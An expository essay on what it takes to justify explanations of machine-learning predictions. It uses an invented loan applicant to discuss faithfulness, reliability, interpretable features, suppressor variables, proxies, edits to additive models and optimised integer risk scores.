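# Justifying Explanations of Machine-Learning Predictions: Models with Measurable Features and Opaque Deep Networks

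## What is needed to justify an explanation of a prediction?

Machine learning is a way of building programs that make predictions from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. In supervised learning, the examples are past cases with known outcomes. For example, a lender may have records of thousands of old loans, with some facts about each borrower and whether the borrower repaid. The facts are called features, and the records are called training data. A fitting procedure searches for a function, called the model, that predicts the outcomes from the features with as few errors as possible. When someone applies for a loan, the lender enters the applicant's features into the model and gets a prediction, usually an estimated probability of default. If that probability is above a cut-off, the lender refuses the loan.

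Models differ greatly in how easily a person can follow them. A short scorecard that adds and subtracts points for a handful of features is interpretable, because anyone can read its arithmetic as the explanation of its result. A deep network passes its inputs through many layers of simple units, with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers between them, and it is opaque. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, grants that every step in a network can be inspected as mathematics. This helps very little, because nobody can disentangle how so many inputs act on one another. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanations for opaque models, in which a separate method accounts for a prediction the model has already made.

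Take an invented applicant for a personal loan. The lender has four features for her:

- an income of $48,000 a year
- a debt-to-income ratio of 42%, meaning that her monthly debt payments take up 42% of her monthly income before tax
- seven months since her last missed payment
- five applications for credit in the past six months

All four are measurable features because each has a stated definition and a procedure for getting its value, which someone else could check. The model puts her risk of default above the cut-off, and the lender refuses the loan. She asks why, and an employee tells her it was because of her debt.

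### Three claims in one answer

The employee's answer combines three claims, any of which can be false while the other two are true. The first is that the model used her debt ratio and that the ratio pushed it towards refusal. If so, the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model computed. The second is that the model is reliable, or right often enough about people like her. The answer also assumes that debt is an acceptable reason for a lender to count against an applicant.

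Suppose the model predicts well and nobody objects to lenders considering debt, but her five credit applications, not her debts, took her over the cut-off. People with heavy debts tend to apply for credit often, so a post-hoc method that works from the pattern of refusals could easily pick out debt instead. The employee's answer would then be unfaithful. If she spends a year paying down her debts while applying for better credit cards, the lender will probably refuse her again.

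In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) illustrate a failure of reliability with an imagined hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue. The model classifies Yaojun, a vegan, as high risk, and the hospital tells him that he would not have been at high risk if he ate meat. This is true of the model, and diet is a sensible factor for a hospital to consider because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to cause excess iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue does not hold for him. A model can be right about 95% of patients overall and still be unreliable for patients like Yaojun.

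A model can be perfectly clear and still rely on an unacceptable reason. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a simple, effective algorithm for ranking patients who need an organ. It weighs legitimate factors in the right proportions, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Nobody would accept that rule, even though everyone can see it. Ranking patients is not the same as predicting something about them, so a lending example fits better. In a town where one ethnic group has long earned less and defaulted more, a model that uses ethnicity as a feature may predict default well, and the lender may describe honestly how it works, but ethnicity is still not an acceptable reason to refuse a loan.

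The refusal can be a mistake even if all three claims are true, because the 42% might be wrong. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank turns down her mortgage application because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The bank's figure might be wrong because of a clerical error, a bad formula or an out-of-date record. Aisha can work out the ratio herself, so she can catch the error if she learns what figure the bank has on file.

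### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

The distinction between reading a model and explaining it afterwards owes much to Lipton (2016). In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he divided interpretability into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and it comes in several degrees. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure, which might, for example, be proven to always converge on a single solution. Post-hoc explanation covers whatever people can learn from a model without revealing how it works, such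 as from a picture of the image regions that most affected the output or a list of similar past cases.

By these definitions, a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, is not automatically more interpretable than a network. Nobody can simulate a linear model with thousands of features, or say what its parts mean if the features are heavily engineered. But a four-feature scorecard for the loan applicant passes both tests. Lipton notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and cited interpretability as a motive.

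With a model that small, an explanation is almost automatically faithful because it is the calculation. The faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation must be shown separately, and there is usually nothing to check the explanation against. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, add that several explanation methods may agree and all be wrong. Lipton worried that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people would end up with plausible but misleading ones, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to cover racial or gender discrimination.

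Zerilli thinks that critics of post-hoc explanation ask for too much. Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over a human office, the norms for explaining decisions in that office should still apply, unless something special about the machine justifies different ones. Human brains are opaque too, yet we accept a town council's explanation of a ban on tall buildings if it gives the two or three considerations that mattered to most members. Zerilli concludes that an explanation is often adequate if it is brief enough for a person to take in and lets that person predict the model's outputs, including on new inputs, significantly better than chance. The explanation may idealise and leave out nearly everything else.

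Zerilli describes an American risk-assessment tool for offenders that used 137 variables, although researchers could predict its results from age and number of previous convictions. In another example, a post-hoc method showed that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People can see that this is a bad reason without a fuller account of the network. Zerilli claims that such explanations let someone who knows the field judge a decision, not that they make the decision a good one.

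This argument is persuasive about catching bad reasons but weaker when the person who gets the explanation intends to act on it. Zerilli discusses a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race, although race is not an input. Zerilli says an explanation that cites race would be "in some measure misleading" but valuable so long as it predicted the scores. A lawyer contesting the score would surely want to know whether the model used race itself or only features that correlate with it. Similarly, debt may predict a loan model's refusals very well across past applicants simply because debt correlates with credit applications. If an applicant pays off her debt and keeps applying, that correlation no longer holds for her. She needs an explanation that predicts what the model will do after she has acted on it, which is much harder than predicting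 ordinary cases better than chance.

### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons that make the decision acceptable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier work on algorithmic decisions. A justification can work by explaining how the decision was made, but it doesn't have to, according to a survey quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026).

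Philosophers of action draw a matching distinction between normative and motivating reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, normative reasons are roughly those that favour or justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer, while motivating reasons are those that the agent takes to favour it and that guide her in acting. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with John, who gives blood to find out whether he has a blood-borne disease, since the donation service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

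Babic and colleagues use the distinction between motivating and normative reasons to argue that a reliable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it. Post-hoc methods, they say, are meant to provide motivating reasons but cannot. One such method, LIME, fits a simple linear model around a single case. If it explains Steve's loan refusal with one set of weights, it will explain Stacey's with another, because a straight line can touch a curve at a point but cannot follow it everywhere. This argument is weaker than they suggest, because the slope of a curve changes from place to place, so two different local explanations could both be correct. In their view, people need normative reasons, which do not depend on seeing inside the model. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol because of its record and the institutions that test drugs, although nobody fully understands how it works.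 An appeals court reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion, not the judge's psychology. Someone justifying a patient's place in a queue for kidneys would consider need, the likelihood that the transplant succeeds and the expected benefit, and might require that race play no part.

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, likewise hold that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for justified use. This seems right for the decision to deploy a model, which is also the decision that Huang and Grote want to justify. They argue that experts establish a model's reliability by testing it on cases it has not seen, which does not require anyone to understand it, and that the public is entitled to assurance that experts have done so. Fairness and legitimacy need separate arguments, but these too are largely about the model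 as a whole.

A single refusal is harder to justify without an explanation, and two of Babic and colleagues' examples show why. They concede in a footnote that an appeals judge would care about evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. And people lose trust in the organ algorithm when they find out about the red sports car, which is a fact about what the algorithm computes. Checking the overall pattern of outcomes, as Babic and colleagues recommend, might never reveal a rule that affects so few patients. If a lender's model refused the applicant because of her ethnicity, the lender could not justify the refusal by pointing to the 42% in her file, however good a reason 42% would have been. The refusal is justified only if the acceptable reason made the difference, and only a faithful explanation can establish that it did.

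Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, also puts justification above technical explanation, but asks for reasons that the applicant can act on. A borrower can do nothing with the information that her age contributed 40% towards a rejection. Górski cites research in which lawyers saw texts with the passages that had most influenced a classifier highlighted, and did not know how to interpret the highlighting. In court, a judge who relies on an expert cannot simply report that the expert decided, and Górski proposes the same standard for a bank that relies on a credit score. The bank would have to give the applicant the facts of her case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument that connects them. Górski interprets European consumer credit law as imposing this duty.

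A bank could write such an argument for a refusal that its model reached on quite different grounds, and acting on the argument would then not help the applicant. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) avoids this problem by defending a right to both normative and causal explanations. This right is based on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to make their case to decision makers and to plan around their rules.

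The two parts of that interest require different information. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims at a better decision next time, from contestability, which aims at getting the past decision revoked. Recourse depends on features that the applicant can change, such as her debt, while a challenge on grounds of discrimination usually depends on features that she cannot change. An explanation that cites her debt may help her plan her next application without giving her grounds to contest this decision, unless the debt figure is wrong.

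### From the model to the world

People also readily take the employee's answer to mean that high debt makes borrowers default. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that reliability and faithfulness, however great, cannot by themselves support a causal claim like this. They write $f$ for the real phenomenon, $h^*$ for the model and $g^*$ for the explanation. Testing reliability means comparing the outputs of $h^*$ with the outcomes that $f$ produces, and testing faithfulness means comparing $g^*$ with $h^*$. Neither test covers the causes and mechanisms inside $f$, so even together they cannot show that the model works the way the world does.

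Their clearest example is a set of deep networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Post-hoc maps correctly showed that they relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that distinguish left from right. To check this, the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's images, and the predictions shifted much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The markers correlated with the diagnosis because the positive and negative images had come from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

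Testing on more hospitals exposed that shortcut, but it would not expose one that held everywhere. If patients' posture during the X-ray correlated with the diagnosis in every testable population, a model that relied on posture and a model that relied on signs of disease would perform identically. Oh and Jin then consider a case with no shortcut. Two models could match the phenomenon on every possible input, one by the same internal steps as the phenomenon and the other by different steps, and both could have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who took the first model's explanation to be true of the phenomenon would be right only by luck.

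Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model justifies belief in its predictions, so they would not object to a lender using one to estimate risk. They object to the further step of inferring causes from the model, though they allow that explanations can suggest hypotheses to test. They write about opaque models in science, but their argument seems to apply just as well to a model that anyone can read. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that relied on the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Similarly, the lender may be able to tell the applicant truthfully that a lower debt ratio would improve her score. To tell her that it would make her less likely to default, the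 lender needs evidence from outside the model, such as a study of what happened to borrowers after someone reduced their debts.

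## Which features can serve as reasons?

The employee could give the applicant's debt as a reason because the lender's model has a column for her debt-to-income ratio. To use that answer, the applicant has to know what the column contains. The ratio needs a definition that specifies which debts count, a unit (here a percentage), and a known source, such as a credit bureau's file. Somebody should also know how often that source is wrong. The applicant has to mean the same thing by "debt" as the lender does. If the lender counts a loan that she co-signed for her brother, and she has never thought of it as hers, the answer will confuse her even though every figure is right.

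A feature described in plain words may still not work as a reason. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) draw on their work explaining models to professionals in five fields. In one project, social workers screened reports of possible child abuse using a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came from a linear model with more than 400 features, which people had chosen by hand and named in ordinary English. The social workers could see how much each feature contributed to the score, but most of their confusion and distrust still came from the features, one of which read "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

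Zytek and colleagues divide the loose term "interpretable feature" into several properties. A readable feature has a name in words or codes that the user knows, so a feature called x12 is not readable. A human-worded feature is also phrased as the user would phrase it. The screeners, for example, preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings" marked false. An understandable feature refers to a real-world quantity that the user can reason about, such as age but usually not the logarithm of humidity. A meaningful feature is one that users have reason to believe is related to the outcome. Features can also be abstract concepts that experts build from several columns, such as a student's "participation" in an online course.

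Users can trace a trackable feature back to the raw data, and they can recompute a simulatable one. "Test grade over time" is trackable because it comes from a student's test grades, but it isn't simulatable because it could mean the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average. The debt-to-income ratio becomes simulatable once the lender publishes its formula. The taxonomy has no property for how often a feature's value is wrong, though this probably matters to a refused applicant at least as much as the feature's wording.

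Developers instead want features that are predictive, meaning that they correlate with the outcome, and model-ready, meaning that they are in the form that suits the model best. In a model of cars' top speeds, normalised horsepower is both, but a driver could not reason about a normalised value of 1.3. A car's colour is easy to understand but is a poor predictor of its top speed.

### From the model's columns back to the applicant's

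Developers often standardise a feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose past applicants had an average debt ratio of 30%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The applicant's 42% then enters the model as 1.0. If the model is linear and its weight on this feature is 0.6, her debt contributes 0.6 relative to the average applicant. The scale is usually log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. Developers can easily reverse the standardisation in the explanation by printing 42% beside the 0.6, or by stating that each percentage point adds 0.6/12 = 0.05.

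One-hot encoding replaces a column of categories with a yes-or-no column for each category. A tenant might then get separate contributions for renting, for not owning her home outright and for not having a mortgage. Adding them up gives the single contribution for housing status that she would expect to see.

Principal component analysis is harder to reverse in a useful way. It replaces correlated columns with a smaller number of weighted mixtures that keep as much of the variation as possible. Suppose one mixture is 0.7 times standardised debt plus 0.7 times standardised credit applications, and a linear model gives it a weight of 0.5. Each original column then has a weight of 0.35. In general, if $w_k$ is the weight on component $k$ and $v_{jk}$ is the weight of feature $j$ within that component, feature $j$ has weight $\sum_k w_k v_{jk}$. This describes the calculation exactly, but the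 model could not weight debt and applications separately, so debt would get the same weight as applications even if only applications predicted default. A nonlinear model has no fixed weight for each column, so the developer has to treat the mixing step and the model as one function of the original columns and apply a post-hoc method to that function.

An embedding turns a word or category, such as an employer's name, into a list of learned numbers. These numbers have no units or definitions, so nobody could check whether one is correct. The sum of their contributions shows how much the employer affected the prediction, but not what about the employer counted against the applicant.

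### A weight on a feature that predicts nothing

A feature can have every clarity property in the taxonomy and still be a bad reason. Suppose a lender records each borrower's card balance, but the balance includes work expenses that an employer will repay. Let $z$ be the borrower's own debt and $d$ the work expenses, so the recorded balance is $x_1 = z + d$. A second column records the expenses alone, $x_2 = d$. Assume that default depends only on $z$, and that $z$ and $d$ are unrelated.

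On its own, $x_2$ is useless for predicting default. The balance $x_1$ is only partly useful. If $z$ and $d$ vary equally, the best linear estimate of $z$ from $x_1$ (measuring both from their averages) is $x_1/2$, and it leaves half the variance of $z$ unexplained. With both columns, however, the model can compute

$$x_1 - x_2 = (z + d) - d = z,$$

which is exactly what it needs. The best linear rule therefore gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, as large as the weight on $x_1$, although $x_2$ says nothing about the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, also solve a more general case, in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best weight on $x_2$ is then $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight on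 $x_1$, so it can even be the larger of the two.

Suppose a borrower has a balance of $5,000, of which $2,000 is work expenses. An employee could truthfully tell her that her work expenses counted in her favour. If she took this as advice and travelled more for work, her balance and her work expenses would rise by the same amount, and her score would not change.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees the weight on age may conclude that age affects the disease. Haufe and colleagues show that most popular post-hoc methods also assign importance to suppressors such as age. They object to calling linear models and generalized additive models (GAMs, which add up one curve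 per feature) interpretable, because their weights and curves can be misread in the same way. The weights 1 and −1 alone don't show whether a model is cancelling noise or combining two independent pieces of evidence.

They prefer to measure how each feature varies with the model's output, $\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f(\mathbf{x}))$. In the card example the output is $z$, so the covariance is $\mathrm{Cov}(z+d, z) = \mathrm{Var}(z)$ for the balance and $\mathrm{Cov}(d, z) = 0$ for the expenses. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to GAMs.

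The covariance is useful to a scientist who wants to know which features are associated with default, but less useful to the borrower, because the lender's model did subtract her expenses. If a clerk had entered them as zero, the model would have counted $5,000 as her own debt, and an explanation that gave the expenses column no credit would have hidden the error. If the lender understands how the model uses the second column, a better solution is to subtract the expenses before training and give the model one column for the borrower's own debt. That column is an abstract concept in Zytek and colleagues' sense, and she would recognise it as a reason.

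### Asthma and pneumonia

The asthma pattern that Lipton described was real, unlike the apparent link between work expenses and default. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the mid-1990s project that found it. Researchers on the project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. A program that learned if-then rules learned one that said asthma lowered the risk of death, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

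The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had surely learned the same thing. The researchers knew of several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma feature, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If hospitals also treated pregnant women aggressively, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could find the weight on asthma and set it to zero or make it positive.

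Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with added terms for some pairs of features on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients and 46 features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the earlier researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive care explained these patterns too.

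The unedited model is fine for forecasting what happens under the usual care. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. So whether asthma is an acceptable reason for a low score depends on the decision the model is used for. The same could happen in lending. If, before each due date, staff had phoned every borrower with a recent missed payment, those borrowers might have defaulted less than others, and a model would learn that missing payments is a good sign.

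### Proxies, errors and blanks

A lender can leave ethnicity out of a model and still use a feature that stands in for it. If one group has defaulted more than others, a postcode may predict default only because it indicates the group. The lender can check whether the postcode still predicts default among borrowers of the same ethnicity. If it doesn't, the postcode is purely a proxy. Otherwise it carries some other information, though using it may still be hard to defend. The lender needs records of ethnicity to run this check, even though the model leaves ethnicity out.

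COMPAS, a proprietary American tool that scores offenders' risk from 137 questionnaire items, raises similar doubts. Hundreds of jurisdictions use it, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) object that one item, which asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, is a direct proxy for socioeconomic status.

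Rudin and colleagues also think that critics of COMPAS may have mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race. The news organisation ProPublica modelled COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that being African-American raised the score even after controlling for criminal history and sex. Its analysis assumed that the effect of age was linear. Rudin and colleagues estimate that each extra year lowers the general score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. Because age correlates with race, part of the effect of age can appear as an effect of race if a model gets the age curve wrong. After subtracting their own age curve from the scores, they found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, but they cannot confirm this without the company's formula.

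Even a weight on the protected trait is ambiguous. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may use the trait to remove its influence from another feature, just as the expenses column was used to remove noise from the card balance. For example, if a test understated one group's ability by a fixed amount, a model would need group membership as an input to add the points back.

Even an unobjectionable feature can have the wrong value for a particular person. In 2016 a New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high COMPAS score. According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), he found an error in one of the inputs. The company that makes COMPAS kept the weights secret, so he could not show how much the error mattered or persuade anyone to correct it. He won parole the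 next year with the score still uncorrected. With a published formula, the loan applicant could show the effect of such an error. If her true debt ratio were 37% rather than the recorded 42%, she could multiply the five-point error by the weight of 0.05 and show that it had added 0.25 to her log-odds of default.

The more inputs a model has, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that if people mistype 1% of the entries for COMPAS's 130 or more factors, over half of the surveys will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%, for 130 entries and about 4% for a model with the applicant's four features.

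Errors in the training data also distort the weights. In the card example, the work expenses act like a random error in the record of the borrower's own debt, and without the second column the best weight on the balance falls from 1 to a half. A badly measured feature will therefore get too little weight, and features that correlate with it may get more to make up for this.

Missing values also cause problems. The applicant last missed a payment seven months ago, but a borrower who has never missed one has no such number. If the lender's software enters 0, the model cannot distinguish this borrower from someone who missed a payment this month. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0 and none had a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because hospitals had coded everyone in the normal range as 0. Patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate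 kidney damage, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look well. The child-welfare model lowered a family's risk score considerably when two parents' dates of birth were missing, and one expert could not imagine why that would protect a child.

Zytek and colleagues recommend marking values that software has filled in, so that people do not mistake them for measurements. Some developers go further and set a blank's contribution to zero. They thereby assume that the reason for the blank should not count, and they give applicants with bad figures a motive to leave those figures out.

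### Repairs and their assumptions

If developers know which way a feature ought to act, they can impose a monotonicity constraint, which might require that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. They can do this during training or afterwards. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool called GAM Changer for editing a finished GAM, whose curves consist of flat steps. If step $i$ has height $f_i$ and contains $n_i$ cases, the tool finds new heights $g_1 \le g_2 \le \dots$ that minimise

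$$\sum_i n_i (g_i - f_i)^2.$$

For example, three steps at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, with 300, 100 and 300 borrowers, break the rule at the last step. The method merges the last two steps at their weighted average of 0.35 and leaves the first at 0.2.

The constraint assumes that the direction is right over the whole range it covers. Fever and low body temperature can both be signs of sepsis, so a physician working with Wang and colleagues imposed a rising curve only between 104 and 105.5°F. Wang and colleagues also showed seven data scientists a model of loan repayment in which the chance of repayment rose as the debt-to-income ratio went from 0% to 3%, stayed level up to 8% and then fell. Five of them thought the initial rise made sense, because people with hardly any debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five still flattened it, one because other features, such as the number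 of open accounts, would account for inexperience, and the other because they did not want to punish people for having no debt. Retraining the model could test the claim about other features, but data cannot settle whether a lender should hold a lack of debt against someone.

The same two participants had to remove odd patterns at work because lenders must give applicants explanations. Editing the curve also changes the predictions, so the explanation remains faithful, even though the edit may resemble tidying up an explanation to please its audience, which worried Lipton.

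Editing a model by hand can correct patterns that no general rule covers. Wang and colleagues' pneumonia model predicted that risk dropped sharply after age 100, perhaps because there were so few patients that old. A physician judged it safer to give patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample, disproportionately women, and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The team also removed the effect of asthma, though they acknowledged that asthma might actually raise the risk.

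Such edits assume that the expert's judgment is more reliable than the data, and testing on past cases cannot confirm this. The old records reflect the intensive care that asthma patients received, so a correct edit may well make the model less accurate on those records. Related features may also retain part of the pattern that the editor wants to remove. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues (2023) show that dependence between features can make a GAM's curves much harder to interpret, and they propose a training penalty that reduces this dependence. One of the data scientists worried that anyone in charge of a model could add whatever relationship they liked. GAM Changer helps auditors by recording every edit and letting users reverse it, but this does not ensure that the edits are correct.

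Another remedy for the asthma problem is to give the model information about earlier care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes adding a feature for whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist and retraining the model, which would then probably show that asthma itself raises the risk. This works only if hospitals recorded these visits and some patients with asthma had none. Otherwise the model cannot separate the effect of asthma from the effect of seeing a specialist.

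Causal feature selection applies similar reasoning to the whole model. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, starts from a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable with arrows pointing to it gets its own interpretable model, which uses only that variable's direct causes. To estimate the effect of changing one variable, the analyst passes the change along the arrows. An ordinary model lets people change one input while holding the others fixed, which can describe an impossible case. The applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,680 of it towards her debts, a ratio of 42%. If her income rose to $5,000, the ratio would fall to about 34%. Raising her income in the model while leaving the ratio at 42% would implicitly add $420 to her monthly payments.

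A feature can predict an outcome very well without causing it. Neither the recorded card balance nor the work expenses cause default, so a lender who kept only causal features would discard both columns and lose a perfect prediction, unless the lender first subtracted the expenses from the balance to get the borrower's own debt. The method also assumes that the graph's arrows never form a loop and that no strong common cause is missing. Zapata Gonzalez concedes that nobody can confirm in practice that a graph is exactly correct, but argues that drawing one at least exposes assumptions that developers would otherwise leave unstated.

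## How does a model built on measurable features explain its own predictions?

Lenders often score the log-odds of repayment instead of default, so that a higher score is better. This only reverses the signs. The simplest way to compute such a score is the weighted sum of a logistic regression. Suppose the lender has fitted this formula:

$$s = 1.0 - 0.05\,(D - 24) - 1.2\,M + 0.02\,(I - 43) - 0.1\,(A - 2)$$

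Here $D$ is the debt-to-income ratio in percent, and $M$ is 1 if the borrower missed a payment in the past 12 months and 0 otherwise. $I$ is income in thousands of dollars, and $A$ is the number of credit applications in the past six months. The reference point is a typical approved customer with a debt ratio of 24%, no recent missed payment, an income of $43,000 and two recent applications. This customer scores the baseline of 1.0. Each of the other terms is a contribution, the amount that a difference from the typical customer adds to or subtracts from the score.

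For the applicant, the calculation is:

- baseline: +1.0
- missed payment seven months ago: −1.2
- debt ratio of 42%: −0.05 × 18 = −0.9
- five recent applications: −0.1 × 3 = −0.3
- income of $48,000: +0.02 × 5 = +0.1
- total: −1.3

Her estimated probability of repayment is $1/(1+e^{1.3})$, or 0.21. The lender's cut-off is 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0, so it refuses her. (A real lender would want a much higher probability than 0.5, but this cut-off keeps the arithmetic simple.)

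The list above is both the calculation and the explanation. Her missed payment counted most against her, followed by her debt and her applications, while her income helped slightly. The employee who told her the reason was her debt had named only the second-largest factor.

The missed-payment term was the largest reason for the refusal, but she would still be refused if it alone were zero, with a score of −0.1 and a probability of 0.48. If only the debt term were zero, her probability would be 0.40. If both were zero, her score would be +0.8 and her probability 0.69, so she would get the loan.

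The ranking is a poor guide to what she should do next. If she waits six months, applies for no credit and misses no payments, her missed payment will be more than a year old and she will have no recent applications. Her score will then rise by 1.2 + 0.5 to +0.4, a probability of 0.60, without her paying off any debt. She could also reach the cut-off through debt alone by getting her ratio down to 16%, because a term of zero only means that she matches the typical customer, and she can do better than that.

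The contributions add up exactly in log-odds but not in probability. Removing the missed-payment term raises her probability by 26 percentage points if the debt term stays, and by 29 if the debt term has already been removed. An employee who told her that the missed payment lowered her probability by 26 points would also have to say what else was held fixed.

A points-based scorecard is the same calculation in more convenient units. If the lender multiplies every term by ten, the applicant starts with 10 points, loses 12, 9 and 3, gains 1 and ends at −13. Most scorecards also divide each feature into bands and give each band a fixed number of points, so nobody has to multiply.

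### What the contributions are measured from

The lender could have chosen another reference point without changing any prediction. Suppose past applicants had an average debt ratio of 30%, an average income of $43,000 and an average of three recent applications, and a quarter of them had recently missed a payment. Measured from this average, her debt contributes −0.6 instead of −0.9. A developer could also multiply each raw value by its weight, which is the same as measuring every feature from zero.

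| | Typical approved customer | Average past applicant | Zero on every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.54 |
| Missed payment | −1.20 | −0.90 | −1.20 |
| Debt | −0.90 | −0.60 | −2.10 |
| Applications | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Income | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.96 |
| Total | −1.30 | −1.30 | −1.30 |

In the last column, debt is the main reason for the refusal, and her modest income looks like a great strength. That column compares her with a person who has no debts and no income, which is probably not the comparison she had in mind when she asked why the lender refused her. All three columns are faithful, but they use different reference points. The first seems the best answer to "why me and not your other customers?" A lender that didn't state its reference point could choose the one that put the less awkward reason first.

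### Scores in small whole numbers

People who calculate a score by hand want few features and small numbers. Parole officials were using such scores in the 1920s. Doctors use a score called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, reproduce its table of risks, which runs from 1.9% for no points to 18.2% for six. A 78-year-old with diabetes has two points and a risk of 4.0%. A panel of experts, rather than a fitting procedure, chose these features and points.

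The usual way to get such a score from data is to fit a logistic regression and round the weights, but rounding can seriously distort the model. Suppose the lender replaces the applicant's features with yes-or-no conditions, such as a debt ratio above 40%, and their weights happen to equal her contributions. Rounding turns both −1.2 and −0.9 into −1, and both −0.3 and +0.1 into 0. Her score becomes −1 and her probability 0.27. She is still refused, but her two main reasons now have equal weight and the model no longer counts her credit applications.

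Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, avoids rounding by searching for the best whole-number weights directly. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + C_0 \times (\text{number of features used}),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of case $i$ and $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the outcome. The first part is the logistic loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened. The second part charges a price $C_0$ for each feature, so a feature stays in the score only if it improves the fit by more than that. The user limits the weights to whole numbers, for example from −5 to 5, and can add other rules, such as a minimum or maximum number of features.

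There are too many combinations to try one by one, so RiskSLIM uses the shape of the logistic loss to narrow the search. The loss is bowl-shaped, so a flat plane that touches it at one point lies below it everywhere else. RiskSLIM replaces the loss with a collection of these planes, which makes the problem easier to solve and gives a lower limit on the smallest possible loss. The loss of the best score found so far is an upper limit. As RiskSLIM adds planes and rules out groups of combinations, the two limits approach each other. When they meet, RiskSLIM has proved that no better score exists under the user's rules. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 features, it came within 10% of the optimum in nine minutes and found the optimal score after 234 minutes.

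The proof helps a hospital or lender work out why a score predicts badly. If the score was made by hand, they can't tell whether the procedure was poor or the rules were too strict. If a provably optimal score predicts badly on the data used to fit it, the rules are too strict.

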